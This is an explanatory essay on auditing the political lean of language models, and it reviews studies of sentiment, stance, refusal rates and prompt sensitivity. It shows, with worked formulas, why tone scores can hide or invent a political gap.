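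Some of the apparent support for same-sex marriage in the stance scores may come from models repeating well-known news. The headline "Same Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 US States" reports an event, but it probably resembles the "pro" anchors more than the "anti" ones. Jais, an Arabic and English model, falsely wrote that the United Arab Emirates had legalised same-sex marriage, and Bang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for such fabrications. Since every model supplied its own anchors, a difference between two models' scores may also reflect how sharply each worded its "pro" and "anti" headlines. The direction of a large score is therefore more trustworthy than a ranking of models by the size of their scores.

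### Sentiment towards public figures

In a larger audit, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) examined how models write about 290 public figures, including American presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, as well as leaders of other Western countries. He used their Wikipedia entries to classify most of them as left or right of centre. For each figure, every model answered 15 prompts drawn at random from a set of neutral templates, such as a request for the most important facts to know about the person. This produced 4,350 texts per model. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled each text's sentiment towards the figure as negative (–1), neutral (0) or positive (+1).

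Rozado measured targeted sentiment, the attitude a text expresses toward a particular person, so a grim account of a war need not count against the president who ended it. The 20 conversational models tested tended to write more positively about left-of-centre figures than about right-of-centre ones. Six base models, which were trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, showed a much smaller gap in the same direction.

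Rozado also included LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, two models that developers had deliberately trained on politically skewed text. Each wrote more favourably about its own side, so the measure can detect a strong lean produced by such training. This result does not show how accurately it measures a weaker lean.

The gap may arise because models favour left-of-centre politicians, or because the right-of-centre politicians on the list have more scandals and convictions among their "most important facts". Rozado found that sentiment towards right-of-centre figures varied more, which is what a few very negative cases would produce. Comparing politicians with similar offices and records would help separate these explanations. Even then, warmth towards politicians would be indirect evidence of a model's position on their policies, because a text can praise a senator's courage and career without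 endorsing the senator's views on tax.

#### What the combined ranking mixes

Rozado did not rely on sentiment alone. He combined it with three other measures to rank the conversational models from least to most biased:

| Measure | Text scored | Method | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan vocabulary | Policy recommendations and comments on public figures | Compares the use of 2,000 two-word phrases with Democratic and Republican speeches in Congress | Choice of words |
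| Policy viewpoint | Policy recommendations on 27 topics | GPT-4o mini labels each one left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning | Position, already translated into a political side |
| Sentiment towards figures | Comments on 290 public figures | GPT-4o mini labels each one –1, 0 or +1 | Feeling towards people |
| Political orientation tests | Answers to three online questionnaires | Each test's own scoring, averaged over ten runs | Choices among fixed answers |

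Because the measures use different units, Rozado converted each result to a z-score before averaging the four:

z = (model's result – average result of all models) / standard deviation of the results

A model with a z-score of –2 is two standard deviations below the average.

Converting to z-scores makes the results comparable but discards the neutral point. On the sentiment measure, that point is a gap of zero, which means that a model writes equally warmly about both sides. A model with a z-score of zero is only average for the group, so it leans left if every model in the group does.

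The conversion also gives each measure the same influence on the ranking, regardless of how much the models differ on it. If the models recommended nearly identical policies but varied widely in their warmth towards politicians, the tiny differences in policy would count as much as the large differences in warmth. A model that flatters left-wing politicians but recommends centrist policies could also end up with the same average as one that treats politicians evenly but recommends left-wing policies, and the difference between them would matter to a user who wants policy advice.

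Rozado defends the average by arguing that every method of measuring political bias is open to criticism, so combining methods can offset the weaknesses of each. This works best when the measures make independent errors. Here, the vocabulary measure uses the same texts as the viewpoint and sentiment measures, and GPT-4o mini provides the labels for those two measures. Any political bias in its labels would affect half of the average.

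All four measures put the conversational models left of centre overall. This agreement is better evidence than the models' exact ranking, which Rozado acknowledges might change with a different mixture of measures. The vocabulary measure also has outside support. When he applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets, the results correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' politics.

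### The model as author and as reader

An audit of a model's answers measures the sentiment that the model expresses. When another model labels those answers, as in Rozado's audit, the labelling model's judgements may have a political lean of their own.

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, tested how models read sentiment towards politicians. They took 450 sentences from European political news, divided equally among positive, neutral and negative, and inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each. One sentence says that people "feared or even wanted" a politician to bring down the government over his personal affairs. They chose sentences that did not identify the original politician and adjusted the pronouns for gender. Seven models, including GPT-4o mini, then classified the sentiment towards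 the named politician in six languages, producing nearly 25 million labels.

Since only the name changes, a consistent reader should give a sentence the same label every time. For each sentence, Elbouanani and colleagues measured inconsistency as the entropy of the labels:

H = –(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of positive, neutral and negative labels, and a label that never occurs adds nothing to H. With base-2 logarithms, H is 0 if all 1,319 versions of a sentence get the same label and 1 if half are positive and half negative. A model's inconsistency in one language is the average H over all 450 sentences.

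Every model was inconsistent in every language. The labels were more positive for politicians on the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative for those on the right and far right. The differences were greater in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and generally greater in larger models than in smaller ones. On a scale from –1 to +1, the average was –0.23 for Donald Trump, –0.28 for Marine Le Pen and +0.12 for Jacinda Ardern.

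To check whether the politicians' reputations caused the political differences, the researchers replaced the politicians with fictional people of the same gender, birth year and country. The differences largely disappeared. Small ones remained, partly because the models rated female names slightly higher and the far right had few women.

The fictional names slightly improved accuracy in most cases, so on balance, knowing the politician seems to have made the models worse at recovering the sentiment in the original sentences. Some of the variation could still be justified, because a sensible reader uses what they know about a politician, and the claim that someone "kept all his promises" sounds different when the person promised a war.

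Elbouanani and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a left-libertarian bias in language models. Their experiment covers only the labels that models assign and includes no text that models wrote, so it can't show whether a model that gives Le Pen lower sentiment labels also writes about her more negatively.

Rozado's audit used GPT-4o mini as its labeller, so the sentiment gap it reports between left and right could come from the model that wrote the texts, the labeller or both. Suppose a model writes equally neutral texts about both sides, so the true average for each is 0. If the labeller's bias raises the average for left-wing names by 0.05 and lowers it for right-wing names by 0.10, the audit will report a gap of 0.15 that comes entirely from the labeller. These figures are invented. The labeller's effect on Rozado's texts could be smaller than the effect Elbouanani and colleagues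 found, because they chose sentences whose sentiment is often hard to judge.

An auditor can estimate this effect by swapping names in the stored answers and having the same model label them again. The auditor can also replace the names with a placeholder, as Sheng and colleagues did with "XYZ". This works less well for famous people because details such as "a former president who built hotels" still identify them.

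#### Political personas and a sentiment task

More recent work also shows why a model's accuracy at judging the stance of a text is a poor guide to its political lean. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) told eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families to adopt political personas, such as right-wing libertarian or left-wing authoritarian. They then asked each model whether each of 30 debate propositions was positive or negative towards a specified target. The correct answers came from an existing dataset, and the researchers tested every combination of model and persona with 300 variations in prompt wording and format.

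The personas could greatly change a model's answers to a political questionnaire. On an economic scale from –10 (left) to +10 (right), Gemma 3 12B scored –2.7 with no persona, –7.4 as a Marxist and +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire. In the sentiment task, left-wing and right-wing personas reduced accuracy by similar amounts, 9.9 and 11.1 percentage points respectively when averaged over models and topics. A centrist persona reduced it by only 2.6 points.

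Opposite political instructions produced similar drops in accuracy, so an auditor who saw only the lower accuracy would know that something had disturbed the model's reading but could not reliably tell whether the persona was left-wing or right-wing. Debevc and colleagues suggest that a strong role can pull a model towards that role's view of the issue and away from what the proposition expresses. Because the study covered only 30 topics, 19 of them positive, they treat differences between policy areas as descriptive.

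### Refusals to criticise governments

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), from the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, examined how chatbots treat political leaders. It scored whether models would produce criticism and which side they took on yes-or-no questions. It did not score tone, though the headline of one July 2026 news report on the study, Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026), could suggest that it measured how harshly models write about each leader.

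The Board tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). "Western" describes the second group only loosely. Each place had four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole. Each model received seven requests about each target, five times each, and the test produced 13,524 usable answers.

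Two of the requests, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, asked for criticism. Models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive places and 14% for the permissive ones. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) accurately describes this result as a difference in refusals. Claude, for example, would make a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but declined to make one about the king of Thailand.

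Human reviewers first labelled a sample of answers as refusals or compliance, and the Board used these labels to develop automatic classifiers. On a separate test sample, the classifiers matched the reviewers' agreed labels 97% of the time. The labels depended partly on content, since a limerick with nothing critical in it counted as a refusal. But they did not measure how severe the criticism was, so a mild flyer about Trump and a harsh one about Xi Jinping would both count as compliance.

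Three other requests were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. Refusal rates for these questions did not differ significantly between the two groups of places. When the models answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments and more likely to say that people should not protest against the restrictive ones.

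The Oversight Board classified each opinion as favourable or unfavourable to the authorities, but in the second result the models often explained their "no" by saying that protesting could be dangerous or illegal, rather than by praising the government. That "no" is a position on joining a protest. It doesn't necessarily show approval of a restrictive government, because someone who detests a regime could give a friend the same advice.

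The Board says it cannot determine why the models behaved differently. Training data, deliberate restrictions and general safety training are possible causes. The Board sent its prompts only in English and accessed the models directly rather than through consumer chatbots, so users may see different refusal rates. The comparison sorts governments by how they restrict speech, so it does not place the models on a left–right scale.

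## When a sentiment score gives the wrong lean, and when it will do

A sentiment score can hide a political difference between two sets of answers, and it can also create one. A short formula accounts for both errors. Suppose every answer on an issue either favours or opposes the target. Let p be the share that favour it, a the probability that a favouring answer has positive wording, and b the probability that an opposing answer does. Then:

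positive share = pa + (1 – p)b

The auditor wants to know p, but a sentiment scorer reports only the positive share. Rearranging the right-hand side makes the link between the two easier to see:

positive share = b + p(a – b)

The positive share moves from b when no answer favours the target to a when every answer does, so the difference a – b determines how much the score changes when the model's position changes. When a and b are equal, the score is the same whatever position the model takes. When a is smaller than b, as it was for the tweets on atheism, the score falls as support rises.

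### A real gap that nearly disappears

Suppose two models answer questions about the rent cap. The first favours the cap in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.5, their positive shares are:

first model: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64

second model: 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56

The 40-point gap in position shrinks to 8 points in tone because the formula multiplies it by a – b, which is 0.2. The direction is still right, but the smaller gap is much harder to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 20 answers from each model with correct stance labels, but nearly 600 with tone labels. An auditor who scored the tone of 100 answers from each model would probably report that the two models do not differ.

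In real tweets, a and b can be even closer together. *Stance Detection on Social Media* analysed the tweets that Mohammad and colleagues had labelled and found positive wording in about 35% of those that favoured their target and 33% of those that opposed it. With a – b at 0.02, a 40-point gap in position would appear as a sentiment gap of less than one point. In the tweets about Brett Kavanaugh, a and b are both roughly a quarter. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019) reports negative wording in 56% of supporting tweets in one collection and 54% in another.

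The 35% and 33% are averages over five targets, and an average can hide opposite relationships between tone and stance. Positive wording was a sign of opposition to atheism but of support for Hillary Clinton. Pooling the two targets makes tone look unrelated to stance on either. An auditor therefore needs separate values of a and b for each issue.

### A gap that does not exist

The second error arises when a and b differ between the issues that the auditor compares. Suppose a model favours the target in exactly half its answers on each of two issues. On the first issue a is 0.8 and b is 0.6, and on the second a is 0.4 and b is 0.2:

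first issue: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70

second issue: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30

The model's answers are evenly split for and against each policy, but 70% are positive in tone on the first and 30% on the second. If the left supports the first policy and the right supports the second, the audit will report a large left-wing lean.

In this example, the sentiment score would rank the first policy above the second even if the model opposed the first in every answer and supported the second in every answer. Answers about the first policy would still sound positive 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the second.

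The formula also works for graded sentiment scores if a and b are the average scores of favouring and opposing answers. The result is then the overall average score. Answers that take no position need a third term, which is their share multiplied by c, the probability that such an answer has positive wording. This term can matter a lot for language models, which often decline to take sides.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse*, Chen (2025) put 300 geopolitical prompts to six models and scored the tone of the answers with a classifier trained on tweets. Claude Opus had the most negative balance, –0.172 on a scale from –1 to +1. The main cause was a cluster of answers between about –0.5 and –0.8 in which the model urged caution or declined to answer for lack of information. A model that is more cautious on one issue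 than on another will therefore score as more hostile towards the first, even if it takes no position on either.

### What changes tone without changing stance

Several common features of political answers push a, b or c up or down. The model answers below are all invented.

A grim subject lowers all three:

> Overdoses killed 61 people in this county last year, and most of them died alone. A supervised injection site would prevent some of these deaths, so the county should open one.

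This answer supports the proposal, but its words are about death and loneliness. An opponent would probably write about addiction and crime, so a and b would both be low. Both would be high for a proposal to open a library, so an auditor comparing the two issues would find the false gap described above. Chen acknowledges that wars and humanitarian crises can produce negative scores by themselves, and that prompts containing a false claim can too, because a good answer has to reject the claim. Grief over a setback can cause the same problem. *Stance Detection on Social Media* gives the example "I am sad that Hillary lost this presidential race", which is negative in tone but supports Clinton.

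A grim subject can raise a bias score even when the auditor also measures position, as in Chen's overall bias score. That score gives partisanship a weight of 45% and the strength of the sentiment, positive or negative, a weight of 25%. An even-handed answer about a famine with a sentiment of –0.8 would gain 0.20 points from its tone alone. That is nearly as much as the entire average score of Claude Sonnet (0.208), the least biased of the six models on this measure.

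A model can also support one side by criticising the other:

> The campaign to scrap the bus lanes relies on false figures and reckless promises. Its leaders have shown contempt for people who would lose their only way to work.

This answer supports the bus lanes, although every judgement in it is negative. Answers like it lower a. If opponents of the lanes praise the freedom of driving, b may exceed a, and the score will then give the wrong lean. How often writers argue indirectly like this depends on the issue. Mohammad and colleagues found that 46% of the tweets on atheism expressed an opinion about something other than the target, compared with 27% of those on the feminist movement. This variation is a reason not to reuse a and b from one issue on another.

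When the target is a politician, the facts of a career can determine the score:

> The former governor resigned in 2019 after a bribery conviction, served 14 months in prison and has not held office since.

This is a reasonable reply to a request for the most important facts about someone. It takes no position, so its tone affects c. A targeted sentiment score would be just as negative. Rozado's scores for public figures have the same problem.

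Uniform politeness has the opposite effect to a grim subject and raises both a and b:

> That's a thoughtful question, and people on both sides care deeply about giving children a good start. On balance, the evidence favours ending the school subsidy.

Replacing "ending" with "keeping" in an answer reverses its stance and leaves its tone almost unchanged. If 96% of favouring answers and 94% of opposing ones sound positive, a 40-point gap in the share of favouring answers will appear as a gap of less than one point in the share that sound positive. Two courteous answers can also differ in what they present as the cause, whom they hold responsible and whose complaint they treat as reasonable. Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, argues that the stance of an explanation depends more on these than on its explicit sentiment.

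The hardest case for a sentiment scorer is a selection of facts in level wording:

> The tariffs brought in $30 billion last year, and two steel plants in Ohio took on staff.

> The tariffs added about $400 to the average household's costs last year, and two car plants in Ohio cut a shift.

Neither answer states a position, and both use the language of a business report. But a reader who saw only the first would get a more favourable picture of the tariffs than one who saw only the second. A measure of tone may miss this difference in slant completely.

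### The Princeton field audit

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) measured slant and tone in the same ChatGPT answers in the last days before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races.

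The researchers wanted to know whether ChatGPT's answers depend on what it has stored about a user. Its memory feature draws on earlier conversations, but an audit that sends prompts to a model from a program bypasses this feature. Participants therefore installed a browser extension that submitted the questions through their own accounts. They had told the researchers their party and voting intentions, but the researchers never passed this on to ChatGPT. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. One question was, "How have the tariffs affected the country?"

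The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off, because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing else changes. The project attributed to memory only the difference beyond this ordinary variation. In a hypothetical case, if two answers with memory off differed in slant by 0.5 points on average, and an answer with memory on differed from one with memory off by 0.6, only the extra 0.1 could count as an effect of memory.

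Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of every answer from –3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge was given the four answers to a question together, in random order, without being told which had used memory. The researchers also recorded features that don't require a judge, including each answer's length, its sources, which candidate it named first and its tone toward each candidate.

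The extra difference due to memory was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The project found no substantial difference in tone or in the sources cited, and suggests the slant came from what the answers emphasised. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes the project as reporting that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

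The average shift towards the user's party is small, equivalent to about 0.08 points on the judges' scale, but individual answers sometimes moved much further. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated –3 with memory on. The researchers chose that pair as an illustration, and the low average means that most answers moved very little or that movements in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The results are preliminary and may change as the researchers refine their methods. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a repost dated 18 November, repeats the figures and the warning.

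The lack of a substantial difference in tone is evidence against the explanation that memory made ChatGPT much warmer about the user's preferred candidate. But the judges rated the same answers and found a political shift, so an auditor who had measured only tone would have concluded incorrectly that memory made no difference.

The result also doesn't prove that tone had no part in the slant. If the correlation between tone and slant were 0.2, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations in slant would typically go with a shift of only 0.02 in tone, which a study of 160 people could easily miss. The project reaches its explanation about emphasis partly by ruling out tone and sources, so the explanation depends on how small a change in either the researchers could detect.

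The finding of slant depends on the judges, whose instructions can affect their ratings. Han applied three automatic scoring methods to the same GPT-5.1 answers about pairs of situations. One method gave larger differences when the prompts named social groups than when they described the groups' roles (0.94 against 0.53). Another gave the reverse (0.66 against 0.94). The Princeton design partly protects against this, because a judge that rated every answer as too Democratic would do so with memory on and off, and the error would cancel out. The size of the shift could still change if the judges used a different description of slant.

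### Scorers with leanings of their own

So far we have assumed that the scorer measures tone correctly. But a trained scorer can react to the names in a text, which changes a and b even when the rest of the wording stays the same. Elbouanani and colleagues found this in language models that labelled sentiment towards politicians. Classifiers built to measure sentiment have the same problem.

Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024), in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, audited a Polish classifier that their laboratory had developed. It rates a text from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive), and its ratings correlated at 0.87 with human ratings on test texts, so it was a good scorer by ordinary standards. The researchers gave it the names of 24 well-known politicians, first alone and then inside neutral and political sentences. A bare name has no tone, so a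 neutral scorer should rate all the bare names alike.

Ratings of the bare names ranged from 42.3 to 56.6. Politicians from the right-wing coalition then in government received the lowest ratings. After adjusting for gender, politicians from the centrist Civic Coalition scored 5.8 points higher when their names stood alone, 3.7 points higher in neutral sentences and 2.3 points higher in political ones. Party and gender together explained 52% to 67% of the variation in ratings.

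An error of a few points out of 100 hardly matters for a single text, but it matters much more when comparing parties, because it always goes in the same direction and does not average out.

To find the source, Plisiecki and colleagues retrained the classifier without the 459 training texts that mentioned any of the politicians, less than 6% of the total. The advantage of the Civic Coalition's names fell from 5.8 points to 1.6. Neither the average rating of the texts about each politician nor public trust in the politicians explained the original differences. The researchers conclude that the annotators let their political views influence their ratings, although their instructions were to rate the emotion in the text. The classifier then learned to associate those ratings with the names.

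The evidence about the labellers' politics is less clear. Of the 20 labellers, 15 answered a short questionnaire, and all 15 took a liberal position on gay rights. But politicians from the far-right opposition party Confederation scored higher than those from the governing coalition, which fits dislike of the government better than liberal values. The sample is small, with only two women among the politicians, and the study covers one classifier in one language.

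Plisiecki and colleagues suggest word lists as a safer alternative, since people rate the words one at a time without seeing any politician's name, and other researchers can inspect the ratings. Word lists are less accurate, however. *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction* tested three methods on the Polish texts. The correlation with human ratings was 0.88 for a standard trained classifier, 0.57 for a word list and 0.72 for a new method designed to reduce bias. A word list could also favour whichever side tends to use more cheerful vocabulary. An auditor can run the Polish test on any scorer before using it.

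### When tone is the right measure

None of this rules out sentiment scores for every audit. If a and b are the same for two sides, the formula gives a simple result for the difference between their positive shares:

difference in positive share = (difference in p) × (a – b)

As long as a is larger than b, the difference in tone has the right direction. It understates the gap in position, but an auditor who wants to know only which side a model favours may accept that.

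Prompts that differ only in a name come closest to meeting this condition. An auditor might ask for a retirement toast to a Democratic senator and then to a Republican one, both fictional and with the same record. The subject, the facts and the type of text are the same, and nobody expects a toast to take a position on policy. If the toasts to one senator are consistently warmer, that difference is the unequal treatment the auditor is looking for. Replacing both names with a placeholder before scoring keeps any bias in the scorer from affecting the result.

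Swapping names works less well when the names change the facts that a good answer should mention. Han compared answers about a Black employee and a White employee whose colleagues repeatedly interrupt them in meetings. The answers may justifiably give different explanations if the two employees are likely to face different conditions. Han therefore also used versions that replaced the group labels with roles or spelled out the evidence. These versions made the apparent difference between groups look less secure in 12 of 32 sets of prompts for GPT-5.1 and 11 of 32 for GPT-5 mini. The study is a prototype and concerns social groups, but the same difficulty arises when an auditor swaps a governing party for an opposition party in a question about the economy.

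Tone also works well for answers that resemble reviews, such as an assessment of a single manifesto. For these, the share of supportive answers scored as positive (a) may be close to 1, and the share of unsupportive answers scored as positive (b) may be close to 0. If a is 0.95 and b is 0.05, support of 70% and 30% would appear as positive shares of 68% and 32%, which is close enough for most purposes.

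A single target in the text does not guarantee such values, however. Burnham tested three language models from 2024 on 2,390 tweets about politicians, asking each model separately for a tweet's sentiment, its emotional valence and its stance. All three models matched the human stance labels best when asked for stance, less well when asked for sentiment, and worst when asked for valence. Burnham estimates that a researcher who asks for sentiment to measure opinion should expect the correct label at most about two-thirds of the time. When a capable model does the scoring, asking for stance takes no more effort than asking for sentiment.

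Finally, an auditor may want to measure hostility itself. A model could argue equally often for both parties and still describe one party's voters with contempt. Stance labels would miss this, but a measure of tone or insulting language could detect it. Tone is also what matters in a study of whether political answers have become angrier over time. In both cases, the report should call the result a difference in tone or hostility and avoid the word "lean".

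### Checking the proxy on a hand-labelled sample

To check whether tone is a good enough proxy for stance, an auditor can start by drawing a random sample of answers on each issue and having people label their stance without seeing the sentiment scores. The share of favouring answers that the scorer rated positive estimates a, and the share of opposing answers rated positive estimates b. The auditor needs both estimates for every issue, and separately for each model or political side being compared, because a difference in a or b can create a false gap.

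If support were exactly 50% on every issue, each positive share would equal (a + b)/2. In the earlier example this is 0.7 for one issue and 0.3 for the other, so tone alone would produce a false gap of 40 points. A gap of similar size in an audit is therefore little evidence of a political lean.

Small samples are too imprecise for this check. With 50 favouring and 50 opposing answers, and true values of a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, the 95% margin of error on a − b is about 0.19, so an estimate of 0.2 could reflect a true difference close to zero or close to 0.4. If a model rarely opposes a target, finding 50 opposing answers may require labelling hundreds. Asking the model to write opposing answers on purpose is a poor substitute, since it may word them differently from those it gives unprompted.

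In principle, an auditor who knows a and b can reverse the formula and recover the true level of support:

p = (positive share – b) / (a – b)

With a positive share of 0.64 and the values from the first example, this gives 0.14/0.2, or 70%, which is correct. The same algebra can correct stance labels that contain errors. But dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the estimates. If the auditor estimated b as 0.55 when it was really 0.50, the result would be 60% instead of 70%.

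The next table gives 95% margins of error for the share in favour, estimated with this correction and by counting the hand labels alone. It assumes 400 correctly labelled answers, 70% of them in favour, and enough machine-scored answers to make chance variation in the positive share negligible.

| | a = 0.7, b = 0.5 | a = 0.95, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±4.5 points | ±4.5 points |
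| Sentiment scores corrected with a and b from the same labels | ±23 points | ±2.4 points |

When a and b are far apart, the sentiment scores roughly halve the margin of error. When they are close together, the corrected scores are about five times less precise than the auditor's existing hand labels, so the auditor should drop the sentiment scores and report the hand-labelled result. The auditor should do the same when a or b differs between issues or sides by as much as the gap under study, unless each group has a labelled sample large enough for its own correction.

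## What does not carry over from tweets to model answers

Researchers who label the stance of tweets usually treat the label as evidence of what the writer thinks. An auditor who applies their methods to a language model also adopts their assumptions about where the text came from, how to confirm the label and what kind of prose to expect.

### One answer is a sample

A person's view on abortion usually stays the same from one day to the next, so one clear tweet can be good evidence of what that person thinks. One answer from a model is much weaker evidence, because models generate text partly at random and a change in the prompt's wording, language or assigned persona changes which answers are likely.

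In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, most of them international disputes. For each issue, they asked three versions of a direct question and took the majority stance as the baseline. They then tried four changes: adding an argument for the opposite side, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the question, and translating it into the languages of the countries concerned. Another model labelled the stance of the 3,117 answers, and a human check of 60 labels found 58 correct.

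In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of the four changes altered the majority stance. No model changed its stance on whether Palestinians are oppressed or on whether the 2017 blockade of Qatar was justified. Mistral 7B changed its stance on 19 of the 24 issues, and Grok 3 mini on only five. DeepSeek's answers on Tibet and the South China Sea always defended China's government, but two of the changes altered its answer about human rights in Xinjiang.

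The language of the question mattered most in disputes between countries that speak different languages, where stances reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Türkiye when asked in Turkish.

A reversed question does not always contradict the original. One reversal replaced "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" with "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?", and a model can answer yes to both without being inconsistent.

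*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) varies the task instead of the question. It shares its main title with Oded's study of Reddit comments but tests language models. The paper introduces WorldPOLL, a benchmark of 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians from the ruling and opposition blocs of 23 countries. For each post, a model gives its stance in five multiple-choice formats, then writes a reply to the politician and a comment to accompany the quoted post.

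A comparison of multiple-choice answers, written replies and quote comments from one model, Gemma 3 12B, covered 2,000 cases. In 73% of them, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. In those cases, the multiple-choice stance matched the written reply 60% of the time and the quote comment 55% of the time. All three matched in 714 cases, or 36% of the original 2,000.

To find out why the formats disagreed, two annotators read 30 of the conflicting cases, each with three results. Of the 90 results, 22 expressed agreement or disagreement only weakly, ten missed the post's main point, nine said the post gave too little information, and five were refusals. The model judge mislabeled only three. Much of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from hedging or misreading the post, and a move from "support" to "neutral" is much less serious than one from "support" to "oppose".

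Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, built consistency into the measure itself. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and from surveys of values that social scientists use. Each statement had three versions: the original, a paraphrase and its political opposite. Combining these with ten ways of introducing the question gave 30 prompts per statement, and each of 11 models answered every prompt three times. For the statements of each political side, they computed:

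bias towards a side = share of answers that agree – share that disagree

overall bias = (bias towards the right – bias towards the left) / 2

Overall bias runs from –1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything has a bias of 1 towards both sides, so its overall bias is 0. Faulborn and colleagues would not call that model biased, because political scientists expect the ideas in an ideology to be stable and connected.

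The wording of the prompt could determine whether a base model leaned left or right. Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left after "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right after "Please respond to the provided statement". Instruction-tuned models were mostly steadier and stayed left of centre. However, Faulborn and colleagues discarded a third of all answers because their stance classifier labelled them with less than 90% confidence. Hedged answers are probably harder to classify, so the instruction-tuned models may seem to hedge less than they did.

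### What a model's stance could mean

These results could mean that a model has a stable disposition, which some prompts reveal better than others. The 118 unchanged combinations support this view, as does *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), which tested nine models on contested issues in the United States. When asked neutral questions with no added arguments, the models took the same side at least 95% of the time in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue.

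Another reading is that the prompt produces the stance. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer a 70-item questionnaire as 12 political personas, from moderate to extreme. The persona accounted for 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while differences between models accounted for less than 3% of either. They contrast this with an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, in which differences between models accounted for more than 90% of the variation.

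Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, studied longer texts. They had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages, sometimes for one side, sometimes for the other and sometimes in response to a neutral request. For each model, language and topic, a classifier learned the difference between the two partisan sets and used it to place the neutral passages between them. The three designs point to different causes:

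| | What varied | What accounted for the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Sakhawat and colleagues | Model and wording, with a fixed persona | Model: over 90% |
| Bućan and colleagues | Model and persona, with fixed wording | Persona: 88–93%; model: under 3% |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | Model, language, topic and prompt | Differences between prompts within one model, language and topic: 88%. Of the remainder, language: 62%; topic: 26%; model: 12% |

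These percentages depend on which conditions the researchers varied. Personas that range from revolutionary to hardliner will account for most of the variation in almost any model that follows instructions, as Bućan and colleagues partly acknowledge. The 88% in the last row reflects more than paraphrasing, because the prompts also differed in genre and in the aspect of the topic they raised, and the classifier's scores for single passages matched human ratings only loosely.

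The language effect in the last row varied by topic, so an auditor can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount for Spanish. Amayuelas and colleagues used only one translation of each prompt, so some of the effect may come from the particular wording. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) avoided making new translations by using the official booklets for Swiss referendums, which the government publishes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Consistency across the four languages still ranged from 50% for a Mistral model to 98% for GPT-5.4. Debevc and colleagues found that language shifted scores on a political questionnaire by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a 20-point scale, usually too little to change the order of the personas.

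A disposition can include its conditions. Glass is fragile, for example, even though it breaks only when something hits it. Similarly, a model that reliably favours Greece in Greek and Türkiye in Turkish has a stable tendency that depends on the language, so it would be wrong to call the model pro-Greek or to say it has no tendency. The first two readings are therefore compatible once the auditor states the conditions.

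A third reading is that no one holds the stance. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a player in a game of 20 questions who, instead of choosing an object at the start, only keeps each answer consistent with earlier ones, so several objects remain possible. Asking which political view the chatbot "really" holds may be like asking which object that player had in mind. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) recommends caution about attributing literal beliefs to simple chatbots. Faulborn and colleagues likewise say that there is no intention behind the opinions models voice.

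An auditor can label the stance of an answer without deciding whether the model holds a view. A leaflet can oppose a rent cap even if nobody knows who wrote it, or if its author was paid and didn't care. But readers of an audit want to know the stance of the model's next answer, and the stance of one answer does little to predict that.

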